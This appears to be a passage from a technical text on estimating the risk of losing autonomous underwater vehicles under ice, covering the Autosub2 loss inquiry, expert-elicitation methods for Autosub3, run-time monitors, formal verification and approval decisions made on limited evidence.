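Glider teams can estimate risk by counting failures across hundreds of missions. A team with a single large vehicle has to estimate it another way, as the British team did after losing Autosub2 under Antarctic ice in 2005. According to the National Oceanography Centre, Autosub2 had completed one successful mission beneath the same ice shelf before it was lost on mission 383. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration reports that the Swedish vehicle Ran disappeared on the last planned mission of its cruise. Both vehicles had succeeded under ice before they were lost, so earlier success did not ensure that the next mission would be safe.

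Since no one could examine Autosub2, the inquiry estimated the likely causes. Strutt reported that an abort command was as likely to have caused the loss as a power failure. An abort, which was meant to save the vehicle, would have brought it up under the ice. The inquiry judged that the loss most likely originated in manufacture or assembly (52%), followed by maintenance (25%) and design (14%). It also criticised the team for having no formal procedure to assess technical risk.

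For the successor, Autosub3, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, gave ten outside experts a list of 63 faults from its earlier missions. The experts estimated the chance that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near the coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the answers like this:

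P = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here pᵢ is an expert's estimate and wᵢ is that expert's confidence. In one fault, the vehicle failed to home in on its beacon and headed off in an uncontrolled direction until operators stopped it by sound. The combined results for that fault, and the range of individual answers, were:

| Environment | Combined chance of loss | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2% | 0.1% to 10% |
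| Coastal water | 5% | 0.1% to 20% |
| Sea ice | 15% | 1% to 50% |
| Ice shelf | 48% | 1% to 90% |

A fault that causes only minor trouble in open water may have a nearly even chance of causing the loss of the vessel under an ice shelf. The experts disagreed widely about the risks, and the researchers sorted them into optimists and pessimists. The researchers considered another formula that multiplies the estimates together, but a single estimate of zero makes its result zero, whatever the other experts' estimates. This would have happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water.

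The researchers adapted the Kaplan–Meier method to turn these judgements into a risk for a whole mission. Each fault multiplies the estimated chance of survival by 1 − P/n, where n is the number of missions that got at least that far. If n is 20, the homing fault would reduce the estimate by 2.4% under an ice shelf and by 0.1% in open water.

One expert had earlier estimated the risk of losing Autosub3 on its planned Antarctic campaign at 33 to 48% for the shortest version and 65 to 84% for the longest. The later estimates were 10% and 23%, and the person responsible for the vehicle accepted them. They were lower partly because of a different method and partly because of precautions. The team had fixed a motor fault, and before every mission the vehicle was to run for 28 to 48 kilometres in water where a ship could recover it.

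A monitored run helps Autosub because many of its faults appear early. It would help less with gliders, whose failure rate stays almost constant after the first days or weeks. The estimate also assumed that Autosub3 would become more reliable with each successful mission. That is harder to defend because the Autosub2 inquiry attributed most of the risk to assembly and maintenance, so opening the vehicle between missions could introduce a new fault.

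*A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* records that this risk process supported the decisions to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in 2009 and 2013. The vehicle evidently survived the first campaign, but that does little to confirm the estimate, since even a vehicle with a 50% risk of loss would come back half the time. The paper also adjusts the experts' figures for ice thickness, ice cover and the icebreaking ability of the support ship. An approval should specify these conditions, because the same vehicle may not be safe enough with a different ship.

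### Run-time monitors

Testers cannot try every plan that complex software might produce. A run-time monitor, like the safety monitor described earlier, overrides the planner and starts a fallback action when the vehicle reaches a simple limit. Engineers then have to show that the monitor and fallback work, which is much easier than showing that the planner never makes a mistake.

The OpRegion behaviour in MOOS-IvP, which stops a vehicle that leaves its permitted area, is a simple maritime case. Because it acts only after the vehicle crosses the line, the planner has to draw the line some distance inside the real boundary:

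margin = v(t₁ + t₂) + e

Here v is the speed towards the boundary, t₁ the time between checks, t₂ the time the vehicle takes to turn or stop, and e the likely error in its position. Suppose the survey vehicle is heading for the boundary at 1.5 metres per second through the water, with a current of 0.75 metres per second behind it. With a check every second, a minute to turn and a position error of 400 metres, the margin should be about 540 metres. Most of that comes from the position error, so a faster monitor would barely reduce it.

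A monitor fails along with the planner if both rely on the same faulty sensor. If the depth gauge sticks at 50 metres, the software will report a safe depth while the vehicle sinks. A separate pressure switch would catch this. Monitors can also trigger false aborts. If one does so every 2,000 hours on average, it has a 30% chance of ruining a 30-day mission. Under ice, as the Autosub2 inquiry suggests, a false abort could destroy the vehicle. False aborts should therefore be counted as critical failures.

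### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a rule holds in every situation a model can produce, whereas a test covers only the situations that testers try. If each of a vehicle's 20 components can be either working or broken, there are more than a million combinations. A computer can often check them all, while a sea trial might cover a few dozen.

The Naval Postgraduate School's logic check of mission orders applies this idea at sea. For the survey orders, a program could prove that every possible outcome ends at the recovery point or with the vehicle signalling at the surface. It could also check a rule about the battery, written in the same kind of temporal logic that researchers use for the collision regulations:

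G (battery low → F heading home)

G again means "at all times", and F means "now or at some later time". The survey orders satisfy this rule, but so would orders that let the vehicle wait three days before turning back. A useful version needs a deadline, such as "within one minute".

The proof applies only to the model, so it does not show that the battery gauge is accurate or that the reserve is large enough for the current on the way home. A logic check would also have passed the time limit that sent the vehicle home before it had surveyed block C, because the vehicle followed its orders.

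A planner that learned its behaviour from examples is harder to verify, because engineers cannot easily reduce it to a small set of rules. They can instead verify the monitor and the switch that transfers control from the planner to the monitor. The planner may still make poor choices, but the proof shows that it cannot keep control beyond the limits in the model.

### Deciding on incomplete evidence

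A developer's claim of maturity and a more cautious outside assessment could both be right if they describe different kinds of vessel. MARTAC presents its supervised surface boat as a new benchmark, while Furgolle wrote in January 2026 that fully autonomous underwater operations, in which vehicles adapt to events without help, were at an "embryonic stage".

The Government Accountability Office has questioned whether the Navy will establish a lasting Orca programme, but an approving officer cannot learn from this how often the vehicle breaks down. According to Marine Technology Magazine, similar uncertainty about Snakehead, another large underwater vehicle, led the Navy to choose a commercial one from Oceaneering in 2024. A commercial vehicle may have more hours at sea, but the officer still needs to see a list of its failures and should ask how the maker found their causes. Brito, Smeed and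 Griffiths (2014), in *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems*, warn that failing to find the true cause of a lost link can make vehicles less reliable, because the real fault remains.

If an officer lacks 20,000 hours of evidence, she can approve a shorter mission first, then a longer one if it goes well. She can also choose an area where a stopped vessel would harm no one, and send more than one vessel. If each has a 50% chance of completing the mission, sending four gives a 94% chance that at least one will. This assumes that the vessels fail independently, but a software fault shared by all four could stop them all.

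Approval should lapse when someone modifies the vessel. Spray's developers lost only three gliders on longer missions after October 2011. Two were carrying new sensors or running new code, and the third was on its first voyage.
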